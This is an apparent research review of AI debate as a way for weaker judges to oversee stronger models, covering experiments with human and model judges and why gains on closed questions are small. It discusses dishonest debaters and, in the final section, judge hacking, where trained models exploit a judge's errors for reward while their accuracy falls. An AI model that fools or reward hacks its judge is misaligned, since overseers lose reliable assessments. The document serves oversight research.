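If a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can follow the program line by line on that input and see whether the output is wrong. But if a critic says that an enzyme needs zinc and not magnesium, the judge has no steps to follow. It can compare the claim with what it remembers, but it could already have checked the proposed answer that way without the critic. If it remembers nothing relevant, it has to either trust the critic or ignore it.

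The critic's lead could therefore still help on MMLU or GPQA questions, where a stronger model often knows more than its judge. But the judge would gain mostly by trusting the critic, so its accuracy would depend on the critic's knowledge and honesty. These experiments don't test this.

Many questions fall in between. A GPQA chemistry question, for example, may depend on a calculation that the judge can follow but would not have thought of. If the question is which court has jurisdiction over a dispute, the judge can look for contradictions in the critic's argument but cannot derive the legal rule.

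False objections may also be more common on questions of fact. Critics wrongly objected to 0.8% to 1.7% of all the proposed grids, but to 3.0% to 10.7% of the programs. The researchers think this is because a judge can quickly expose an invented rule by checking it against the puzzle's examples, while an invented program trace looks plausible to a judge that cannot run the program. An invented fact may be even harder to expose, since the question contains nothing to test it against.

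The researchers left mathematics out of the May paper because an answer key shows only whether the final result is right. In one pilot debate, the critic accepted the central step of a proof without checking it, but the answer happened to be correct, so the benchmark would count the debate as a success for the critic. Multiple-choice questions about facts have the same limitation, because a critic can endorse the right option for a false reason and still be scored as correct.

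The researchers recommend testing the critic and the judge on a small set of solutions with known answers before relying on this kind of debate. That would work for factual questions too, as long as someone can establish the answers. If no available expert knew the answers, nobody could measure whether the critic was better than the judge.

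## Experiments that record the judge's belief before and after

Kenton and colleagues measured direct answering and debate in separate runs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer both before and after showing it a debate or a consultancy. They tested people and language models, and concluded that debate corrects people's mistakes but does not help weaker models comparably. Their counts of changed answers suggest that much of this difference comes from how often each kind of judge was right before the debate.

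### A hundred pairs of statements

The closed questions cover ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing, mirror molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. For each topic, Carro and colleagues wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, and the judge has to pick the true one. In one pair, the true statement is that the computer Frontier became the world's first public exascale machine in 2022, and the false one is that it became the first public petascale machine, which would be a thousand times slower.

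Each topic also has two opposing general statements, for example that scientists have or have not developed exascale computing. Someone who believes the false general statement is more likely to pick the false specific ones. The researchers used these beliefs to get about equal numbers of well-informed and misinformed judges. They asked human judges what they believed, and randomly dropped some responses if one side was overrepresented. For language models, they usually put the belief in the prompt, but they also tested models without a stated belief.

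Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Debates lasted three rounds, and the debaters wrote simultaneously, using at most 100 words per turn. Model judges saw each debate in both argument orders. The consultant defended each statement in a separate run.

Debaters also had to argue consistently with their side's general statement. In a published debate about American policy on supersonic flight, this meant one debater had to claim that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, while its opponent kept mentioning Concorde. Lying is harder in this setup than in most experiments, which should favour debate.

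The design has two other weaknesses. No specialists checked the statements, and some are debatable, such as the supposedly true claim that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. Carro and colleagues also don't report how many of the questions Claude Opus 4.5 can answer on its own. They chose it because it outperforms the judges on general benchmarks, but they acknowledge that its lead over the larger judges is narrow. On these questions, it may have had little knowledge advantage over GPT-5.2.

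### What asking twice adds

Asking the same judge before and after each debate shows whether it ignored the debates or corrected some answers and changed as many correct answers to wrong ones. Average accuracy would be the same in both cases. A researcher can get similar information about a language model by matching separate runs question by question. This is impossible with people, because different people answer in each condition and one group may know more. The before-and-after design compares each person with themselves and also records how their confidence changes.

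However, the first answer can influence the second. Carro and colleagues' published prompt for the final verdict includes the model's earlier answer and an instruction to take it into account. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured the effect of seeing an earlier answer in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They had Gemma choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice supposedly from another model and asked again. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When it saw its first answer and got no advice, it never changed its answer.

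Kumaran and colleagues also found that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them, compared with advice that agrees. In a debate, one side always contradicts the judge's first answer. If that answer is right 85% of the time, the contradiction is usually wrong, so a judge with this bias would tend to lose accuracy.

The final prompt also gives the judge instructions that the first does not. It asks the judge to reason step by step, and to rely only on its earlier belief and the arguments, not on general knowledge. The second instruction could hurt a judge that had answered well because of its general knowledge. Carro and colleagues had no condition in which judges answered twice without reading a debate, so they cannot separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the new instructions. Kumaran and colleagues did include such a condition.

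### Language models without an induced belief

The table shows results for the five larger models when the researchers gave them no starting belief. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages. Only Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies.

| Judge | Condition | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.85% | 90.40% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
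| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.93% | 95.96% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.84% | 91.33% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.36% | 84.85% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.38% | 76.56% | 7 of 30 | 22 of 162 |

GPT-5.2's gain was the only significant change with debate (p = 0.044), though Claude Sonnet 4's loss came close (p = 0.068). These p-values are corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, they would be about 0.007 and 0.017, so the evidence that debate hurt Claude is nearly as strong as the evidence that it helped GPT-5.2. Claude's loss with consultancy was slightly larger and was significant (p = 0.041), but its final accuracy did not differ significantly between consultancy and debate.

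Together, the five models changed 42 wrong answers to right ones and 41 right answers to wrong ones. They were right on 865 of 980 judgments before the debates and 866 afterwards.

The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because each model gave about 200 verdicts on only 100 pairs of statements. Carro and colleagues treat the verdicts as independent because verdicts on the same topic were barely correlated, but two orderings of one debate are much more alike than two debates on one topic. If GPT-5.2 usually reached the same verdict in both orders, its 13 corrections and two losses might be equivalent to about seven independent corrections and one loss, which would give a p-value of 0.07 before correcting for the number of tests.

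The three small open-weight models all lost accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen 2.5 7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma's loss was significant. The order of the arguments explains much of the lost accuracy. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect when tested with induced beliefs.

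### Language models with an induced belief

Giving half the judges a false general belief lowered the larger models' starting accuracy to about 50%, close to people's. The model was prompted to respond "authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions".

| Judge | Condition | True belief induced | False belief induced | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% | 52% → 51% |
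| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% | 52% → 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% | 54% → 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% | 50% → 60% |

Debate significantly improved overall accuracy for GPT-4o (p = 0.022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (p < 0.001). After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards the belief the prompt had given them. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude, which seems to have deferred to the consultant regardless of that belief.

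These figures probably don't measure persuasion. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time without an assigned belief, so when the prompt gave it a false one, it was mostly playing the part of someone misinformed. After the debate, its instructions still told it to stay in character, but also allowed it to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept the false answer may have been following the instruction to stay in character. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict between these instructions may account for part of the results.

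The experiments with the small models also included adding demographic details to the prompt and adjusting the models' internal activations to resemble those of a well-informed or misinformed character. Debate produced no significant gain under any of these methods. Qwen with a false belief in its prompt fell from 45% to 14%.

### The human judges

Across the human experiments, 507 people each judged a single debate or consultancy on a topic outside their expertise. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), and average confidence rose from 58 to 68 on a 100-point scale. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

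Besides the 92 people in the debate condition, another 232 read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict alone before discussing it with others. Including them in the comparison gives a better estimate.

| Human group | People | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 of 61 | 7 of 66 |
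| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 of 52 | 14 of 53 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 | 25 of 157 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The headline gain of 16 points is the largest of the three, and the average gain is ten points. The debate-only group happened to start well below 50%, so some of its gain might have come from guessing again, and its final accuracy is not significantly above chance. The combined result is more convincing, because 58 corrections against 25 losses is very unlikely to be luck, and 58.6% of 324 people answering correctly is clearly better than guessing.

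In consultancy, people changed their minds more often than in debate, but about equally often toward the right answer and toward the wrong one. One would expect this if they tended to believe a consultant that was wrong half the time.

Carro and colleagues also asked another 89 people about a different statement on the same topic after the debate, to see whether what they had learned carried over. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, which is not significantly above chance.

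### An earlier study of Covid-19 claims

Salman Rahman and colleagues used a similar design in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 fact-checked claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancies. The published version adds climate claims and puts debate's overall advantage over consultancy at 4 to 10 points.

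GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources, so the questions were not quite closed. Each participant also judged several claims, so the sessions are not independent.

A single advocate can easily mislead people. In 140 consultancies, the judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Only 49.3% of these judges were still right at the end. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all their consultancies, compared with 8.6% of their debates. Sceptical participants improved under both procedures, and debate's 4.7-point advantage for them was not significant.

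Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and Covid-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew their profile, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. Carro and colleagues found no similar effect, perhaps because their induced beliefs bore directly on the statements. A judge who generally distrusts vaccines can still accept many specific claims about Covid-19, but one who believes that exascale computers don't exist can hardly accept that Frontier is one.

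### The kind of judge or the starting point

The counts make it possible to estimate how people would have fared if they had started with the models' accuracy. Let s be the judge's starting accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that it corrects after a debate, and l the share of its right answers that it loses. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − s)c − sl

which is positive only if s is below c ÷ (c + l).

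The 324 people who judged debates corrected 35% of their wrong answers and gave up 16% of their right ones, so debate would raise their accuracy only if it started below about 69%. If they had started at 85% and changed their minds at the same rates, their accuracy would have dropped to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 85% and dropped to 79%.

The five larger models together corrected 37% of their wrong answers, about the same share as people, and changed only 5% of their right answers to wrong ones. Applied to the people's starting accuracy of 48.5%, those rates would have raised it by 16 points. On this measure, the larger models judged debates at least as well as people did. But the models varied widely. From the same starting accuracy, Claude's rates would have produced a gain of only about four points, and GPT-5.2's a gain of more than 20.

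The calculation assumes that the rates don't depend on starting accuracy, which is probably not quite true. People made many of their mistakes because they had never heard of the topic, and a debater can often fix that by mentioning a fact. A model that already answers most questions correctly is left with the hardest ones and any whose official answer is wrong, so its mistakes are probably harder to correct. If so, the models' 37% is more impressive than the people's 35%. The rates for individual models are also uncertain, because each had at most 30 wrong answers to correct.

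The induced beliefs gave the larger models a starting accuracy similar to people's, but those models gained only 3.5 points on average, compared with ten for people. A model told to act misinformed differs from a person who is misinformed, so this comparison is weak evidence for either explanation, including that people are better judges.

Starting accuracy does not explain the small models' losses. People who started at about 70% and changed their minds at the rates above would have stayed close to 70%, but the small models lost between 10 and 25 points, so the paper's contrast between people and models seems justified for them. The larger models' results fit a simpler explanation, that judges that already know most of the answers have more correct answers to lose when they change their minds.

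### Panels of judges

Several judges voting together could cancel out one another's mistakes. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the people who had judged debates into groups of three after the fact and counted each group's majority vote. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, or 45.8% and 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028), but they came mostly from the debates. Individuals were right 58.6% of the time after a debate, so voting added only four to seven points, which is within the margin of error for 72 groups. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not make people more accurate.

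Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 under any voting rule. But the researchers had given most members of each panel the same induced belief, which largely decided the vote. Three-judge panels were right 95% of the time after the debate when the majority had the true belief, and 12% of the time when it had the false one. The average of 54% is therefore weak evidence of how a panel of ordinary judges would do. Requiring the three judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44% (p = 0.022). In panels of seven that mixed different models and demographic profiles, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% (p = 0.006).

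Even a mixed panel may contain fewer independent opinions than it has members. On other judging tasks, the nine language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) made such similar mistakes that they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

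## Why the gains are small

When debaters argue for assigned answers, debate usually improves a weaker judge's accuracy on closed questions by a few percentage points or not at all. Researchers have attributed this to the judges, the debaters, the questions and how they ran the debates. These explanations make different predictions, and existing experiments can rule some of them out.

### Judges that already know the answer

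If a judge would answer a question correctly without help, a debate can't improve its answer but can make it wrong. If this is why the gains are small, debate should help more as the judge's unaided accuracy falls.

Most closed benchmarks leave little room for improvement. GPT-4 alone scored above 70% on each of the ten that Khan and colleagues first tried, and cutting the options to two leaves even less room. A judge that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest scores 70% with four options but 80% with two, so the change of format removes a third of its mistakes before any debate begins.

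Newer models have made this worse. When Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for benchmarks for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they found that most were either noisily labelled or saturated, meaning current models score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. They say current models succeed at broad knowledge tasks, citing MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and at graduate-level science, citing GPQA. Even on questions chosen because few people know the subject, the larger judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* started at 84% to 93% accuracy.

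Wrong answer keys matter more as scores rise. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a judge that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and one that scores 94% alone can gain at most three points. A debate that leads the judge to the correct answer on a mislabelled question lowers its score. Elasky and colleagues found this problem in BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Their debate transcripts exposed so many mismatches between the task descriptions and the tests that the team compiled a corrected version.

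But limited room for improvement can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 7B was the weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues tested, so it should have had the most to gain, yet it scored lower with debate than alone. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that one of two stronger models got right and the other got wrong. Their judges were right about 20% of the time alone, leaving plenty of room to improve, but after a debate they did no better than if they had picked a side at random.

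The saturation of MMLU and GPQA in 2026 mainly affects new experiments. On a saturated benchmark, a researcher can leave room for improvement only by choosing a very weak judge, which may be unable to use the arguments. Saturation can't explain results from 2024, when the judges were much weaker.

### Judges that cannot follow the argument

If judges fail to follow the arguments, they should make mistakes even when the honest debater (the one assigned the right answer) has argued well. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cases by reading 24 debates on closed questions that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had got wrong. Twelve used logic puzzles from PrOntoQA, and twelve used questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions.

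| Cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| The honest debater argued poorly | 1 | 2 |
| The question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater read it in a way that suited its answer | 0 | 6 |
| The judge was inattentive, and the dishonest debater steered it to only part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| The judge could not decide without outside information | 0 | 1 |

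When the judge chose the wrong answer on PrOntoQA, the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. These flaws are easy to see. In the puzzle about Fae the cat, for example, the premises state that every carnivore is not herbivorous, and a false proof made by swapping "is" and "is not" would state that every carnivore is herbivorous. To show the error, the honest debater only has to quote the premise, which the judge can look up.

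The judge and the debaters were also the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it could find a flaw as a debater and miss it as a judge, even after reading where it was. It planned each turn in a private section when debating but had to answer immediately when judging. That might explain the difference, although letting judges reason first did not make them more accurate overall.

The sample is small and consists entirely of failures. Even if the 12 PrOntoQA debates were a random sample of the judge's failures on that benchmark, the true share of logical errors could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The analysis also doesn't show whether the judge would have been right without the debate. Still, more skilful debaters would probably not have prevented most of these PrOntoQA mistakes, because the judge already had what it needed to answer correctly.

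In seven of the 12 TruthfulQA failures, by contrast, the question was ambiguous or the judge lacked information that no debater could reliably supply. Better reasoning by the judge would have helped in at most three cases, the logical error and the two lapses of attention. When a question is ambiguous, the official answer may be only one defensible reading, so some of these verdicts may not be mistakes.

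In the PrOntoQA debates, the opponent often found the false step in an argument, but the judge failed to act on it. This also differs from the failure that theorists have worried about most, obfuscated arguments, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as containing a false step but being so complicated that an honest opponent can only guess where it is. The same paper cites a suggestion by Irving and Askell (2019) that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Gemma 7B's losses fit that suggestion. The PrOntoQA failures suggest that the minimum depends on the task, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, a capable model for its time, still missed contradictions in short proofs.

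Khan and colleagues did a similar analysis of people judging debates about hidden stories and found nearly the opposite. A wrong verdict could have several causes. The honest debater's poor choice of evidence contributed to 67% of them, inattention to 25%, and the judge's invalid logic to only 2%. People may be better judges than Gemini 1.5 Pro, or a story may require less step-by-step logic than a proof. The two studies differ in both judge and subject matter, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

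Jiang and colleagues think disagreement resolution helped their weakest judges because such judges find it easier to verify an agreed answer than to decide between sophisticated opposing arguments. It is plausible that weak judges find it hard to decide between such arguments, but GPT-4o mini was probably not verifying much, because it accepted almost every agreed answer, right or wrong.

### Position and length

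A judge can also be swayed by things unrelated to the argument, such as the order of the answers. Kenton and colleagues found that this position bias was stronger in debate than in the other conditions, so it could hide a real gain from debate.

Suppose that position alone decides a share p of the verdicts and that the judge is right on a share a of the rest. If the right answer comes first half the time, the judge's accuracy is

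(1 − p) × a + p/2

Suppose a judge is right on 50% of the questions it decides by position and 75% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 74.5% if it decides 2% of questions by position, and 72.5% if it decides 10% that way. If the lower share applied to direct answering and the higher one to debate, debate would have to raise the judge's accuracy on the remaining questions by more than two percentage points to match direct answering.

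Judging each question in both orders doesn't recover this loss. It guarantees that the bias favours each answer equally often, which randomising the order already does on average. Kenton and colleagues found the same average accuracy either way, with slightly less variance when they used both orders.

The judge's confidence is not a reliable warning sign either. When Khan and colleagues swapped the answers in debates about hidden stories, GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average when its verdict changed. But they reported that in 25% of cases it reversed its verdict and remained more than 98% confident. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most biased of their judges, and GPT-4-Turbo was about as biased as people.

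Language-model judges also prefer long arguments. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in which debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo favoured the longer arguments. In the main experiments, opposing debaters had the same word limit, so this preference should not have favoured either side much and is a poor explanation for the missing gain.

### Debaters that do not know the answer

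A judge can't learn from a debate what neither debater knows. If this is why the gains are small, debate should do worst on the hardest questions, which fits Khan and colleagues' informal impression of GPT-4's debates on GPQA.

The debaters' ignorance can't have been the main obstacle on all five benchmarks of Kenton and colleagues, because the debater model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered 84% of the questions correctly. If it guessed between the two options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew the answers to 68%. By the same calculation, a judge that scores 75% alone, the illustrative figure used earlier, knows the answers to 50%. If the debaters know everything the judge knows, they also know the answers to another 18% of the questions, about 115 of the 640, that the judge does not.

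Debate can give the judge new knowledge on only those 115 questions, and the judge already guesses half of them correctly. If debate changed nothing elsewhere, a gain of 3.5 points over all 640 questions would require the judge's accuracy on these 115 to rise from 50% to about 69%. A small average gain can therefore reflect a substantial improvement on the few questions where debate could add knowledge. This calculation is only a rough guide, because knowledge can be partial and debate may also help the judge use what it already knows.

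The version of GPQA in which debaters can read an expert's explanation comes close to a direct test, because the debaters no longer lack the relevant knowledge. It is one of the three hidden-text tasks on which, taken together, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. But debaters can also quote the explanation, and the judge can see that the quotations are genuine. A cleaner test would let debaters read the explanation but forbid them to quote it, so that the judge would have to assess the reasoning alone.

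The debaters' ignorance should matter less in newer experiments on the same benchmarks, because a current model that knows the answers to most GPQA questions can explain why an answer is right. The judge may still be unable to check a claim about an unfamiliar reaction or particle.

### Debaters trained to be honest

Honesty training may make language models poor advocates for a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues report that debaters on MMLU and similar benchmarks often conceded, or admitted to errors they had put into a solution to make it reach the assigned answer. Changing the prompt did not stop this, and one small rewording of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on a further 3% of questions.

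Concessions make debate look better than it is. If the dishonest debater concedes in a share c of debates, the judge should get nearly all of those right. A judge that is right in 75% of the other debates would then score about c + (1 − c) × 75%, which is 77.5% if c is 10%. Concessions don't raise the accuracy of direct answering. If the dishonest debater always conceded, accuracy would be close to 100%, but that wouldn't show how well debate works with a model willing to lie. Khan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to optimize debaters for win rate, with each arguing both sides equally often, rather than for judge accuracy.

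A model trained to be honest may also argue badly for the right answer when it believes a different one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. The experiment covered subjective questions and did not measure judge accuracy, so it is unclear how well this carries over to questions with fixed answers. If arguing against its own belief made a debater five percentage points less likely to win, the judge's accuracy would rise by five points on the 84% of closed questions where Gemini 1.5 Pro believes the right answer, and fall by five points on the other 16%. The net gain would be 3.4 points.

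Honesty training therefore cannot easily explain why debate has so little advantage over direct answering. It should have increased that advantage, and a debater that lied well would probably make it even smaller. On the 16% of questions that the stronger model gets wrong, however, honesty training may weaken the argument for the correct answer, and oversight matters most on these questions.

Honesty could also lower accuracy if both debaters drift towards the truth. They may end up making the same claim in different words, leaving the judge no good reason to prefer one. Carro and colleagues therefore required each debater to stick to a general position. Such drift is easier between two similar statements about a technology than between two different numbers or programs.

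### Judges trained to answer questions

Kenton and colleagues suspect that direct answering has an unfair advantage because models are less familiar with judging debates. Developers choose their training methods partly by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks test how well a model answers questions directly. Users also mostly ask models direct questions. If Kenton and colleagues are right, practice at judging should raise accuracy with debate.

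Two attempts to help the judge without training it had little effect. Showing it six worked examples of judging did not significantly improve accuracy, and letting it reason before its verdict did not help either. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that works through the question itself may ignore better reasoning by the debaters. This explanation is speculative, but a model trained to answer questions would tend to treat a request to reason as a request to solve the problem.

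Khan and colleagues went further, but only in debates about stories that the judge could not read. The table shows what they tried.

| Change | Judge | Effect on accuracy with debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four worked examples | GPT-4-Turbo | About 6 points higher |
| Worked examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Lower as the number of examples grew |
| Majority vote over repeated verdicts | GPT-4-Turbo | 4 points higher |
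| Training on the right answers to 569 examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Higher, about level with Claude 2.1 |
| Training on human judges' written reasoning | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Lower |

Worked examples did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo, but training on the right answers did. So although worked examples also failed in Kenton and colleagues' study, where GPT-3.5 was one of the judges, training might still help. Worked examples may fail because the model needs many more of them than fit into a prompt, or because it copes badly with several long transcripts in one prompt.

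Majority voting raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge by four points, eliminating about a fifth of its mistakes. Repeated verdicts on the same debate can cancel out random errors but not errors that the judge makes every time, so some of its mistakes were inconsistent. When an experiment takes only one verdict per debate, all of these mistakes lower debate's measured accuracy. Inconsistent mistakes may also lower the accuracy of direct answering, so voting would have to be tried in both conditions.

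Training a judge may not help as much on closed questions. With hidden stories, the judge may have learned mostly to look for genuine quotations, which closed questions don't have. Training on closed questions could also teach the judge the subject, which would raise its accuracy with or without a debate. A fair test would train one copy of the judge on debates and another on the bare questions, then compare them on new questions. Poor training for the role remains a plausible reason why debate falls short, but there is little direct evidence for it on closed questions.

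### Short or weak debates

Perhaps the judges would learn more from longer or better debates. Kenton and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the procedure at a time:

- Cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy.
- Using each debater's first draft, and not the most persuasive of four, did not substantially lower accuracy, although the selection appeared to make debaters more likely to win.
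- Letting the debaters take turns instead of writing simultaneously made no significant difference.

The first result is the most surprising, because a one-round debate has no rebuttals, which are supposed to make a lie hard to defend. But if the judge can already answer the question, doesn't use the debate or cannot follow it, a rebuttal won't change its answer. On PrOntoQA, the judge tended to disregard a flaw that the honest debater had pointed out, which would make even a perfect rebuttal useless.

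Longer debates can make judges less accurate. In debates of up to six rounds about hidden stories, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped significantly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed about the same. Accuracy under consultancy improved with more rounds, apparently because asking questions made the judge less likely to believe the consultant.

The result on turn order is weaker evidence than it looks, because any advantage from having the last word partly cancels out in the average if each speaker has the right answer equally often. An earlier experiment did find that judges favoured the second speaker, and Carro and colleagues, who cite it, used simultaneous turns to avoid this.

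All of these results come from prompted models. Kenton and colleagues point out that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers some support for this, since an additional round made up for a weaker judge during training.

### Stronger debaters on closed questions

A more demanding test is to replace the debaters. Kenton and colleagues compared Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that used the most persuasive of four drafts. These debaters faced one another in one-round debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them.

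From the results, Kenton and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, the system used for ranking chess players. If debater i has the rating Eᵢ and debater j has Eⱼ, the predicted chance that i beats j is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Eⱼ − Eᵢ)/500))

so a lead of 100 points means a 61% chance of winning. They also calculated two separate ratings for each model, one for when it defended the right answer and one for when it defended the wrong one. The difference between the two measures how much easier it is to argue for the truth.

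On questions about hidden texts, stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On closed questions, the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less between debaters. If weak arguments were the main obstacle, replacing Gemma 7B with Gemini 1.5 Pro should have made a clear difference, since the gap between these models is far larger than any gain from choosing the best of four drafts.

Every debater did better when defending the right answer, particularly on closed questions. A judge that ignored the debaters would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone does not show that truth has an advantage in debate. Suppose the judge picks the right answer to 80% of the questions regardless of what it reads. Whoever defends the right answer would then win 80% of the time. All five models would get the same overall rating, and each would be rated 500 × log₁₀(80/20), or about 300 points,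 higher when defending the right answer than when defending the wrong one. If debaters do much better with the right answer but differ little from one another, this therefore suggests that the judge relied heavily on its own knowledge. Kenton and colleagues give a similar explanation, that judges depend more on the debaters when they cannot see the text.

Part of the advantage may also exist because honesty training made the debaters bad at lying. The judge in this analysis was the strongest of the four, so it needed the least help. But Kenton and colleagues got somewhat similar results with the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge, except that Gemma 7B was rated relatively higher.

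### Different obstacles for different questions

Debate can raise accuracy only when the judge is unsure of the answer, the debaters know it, and the judge can use what they write. Closed benchmarks rarely meet all three conditions. These conditions are close to the one Elasky and colleagues propose for critics.

On broad knowledge questions like those in MMLU, the most likely reason for the small gains is that a competent judge already knows most of the answers. A weaker judge has more room to improve, but Gemma 7B's results suggest that it may be misled as often as it is helped.

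The debaters' lack of knowledge was probably a large part of the reason the gains on GPQA were small in 2024. With stronger debaters, the difficulty is instead the judge's lack of knowledge, since it may have to choose between two confident claims about a fact it has never encountered.

On PrOntoQA, the debaters often argued adequately but the judge reasoned badly. A better judge, or one trained to check each objection against the premises, is therefore more likely to help than a better debater. The same may be true of GSM8K, because its judge has to trace a short program, but Kenton and colleagues did not analyse failed debates on it.

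TruthfulQA needs clearer questions before anyone can say much about how well judges perform on it. Half of the failures that Kenton and colleagues read were due to ambiguity in the question, and a more capable judge or a longer debate would not give those questions a single right answer.

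## Experiments that train models against a weak judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but in almost all experiments so far the verdicts had no effect on the debaters. In training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, and the model shifts towards whatever earned it. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters this way on stories that the judge could not see. Two later studies, from 2026, instead train models on mathematics problems, where the judge sees everything the debaters see.

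### Why prompted results may not carry over

Experiments with prompted debaters could underestimate debate. The theory is about debaters that play to win, and a prompted debater may overlook a flaw that a trained one would learn to find. But training may not produce ideal play either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) argue from tests on a very small model that trained debaters can settle into uninformative strategies.

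They could also overestimate it, because training can teach a model to exploit the judge's errors. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a hypothetical judge accepts 90% of those. The judge also accepts 98% of one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 1% of all answers, and 20% of the other wrong answers. Its verdicts are correct about 85% of the time, and that 1% would barely affect the results of a prompted experiment. But those answers get the highest average reward, so training favours them. If they always got the top score, keeping only the best-scoring of 20 answers to each question would raise their share from 1% to 18%. Researchers call it judge hacking when a trained model raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

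### Training without an opponent

Judge hacking can be severe even on school arithmetic. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K problems. A frozen judge, which training did not change, read each solution without seeing the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the smaller model's results on new problems after 150 training steps with four of the judges.

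| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

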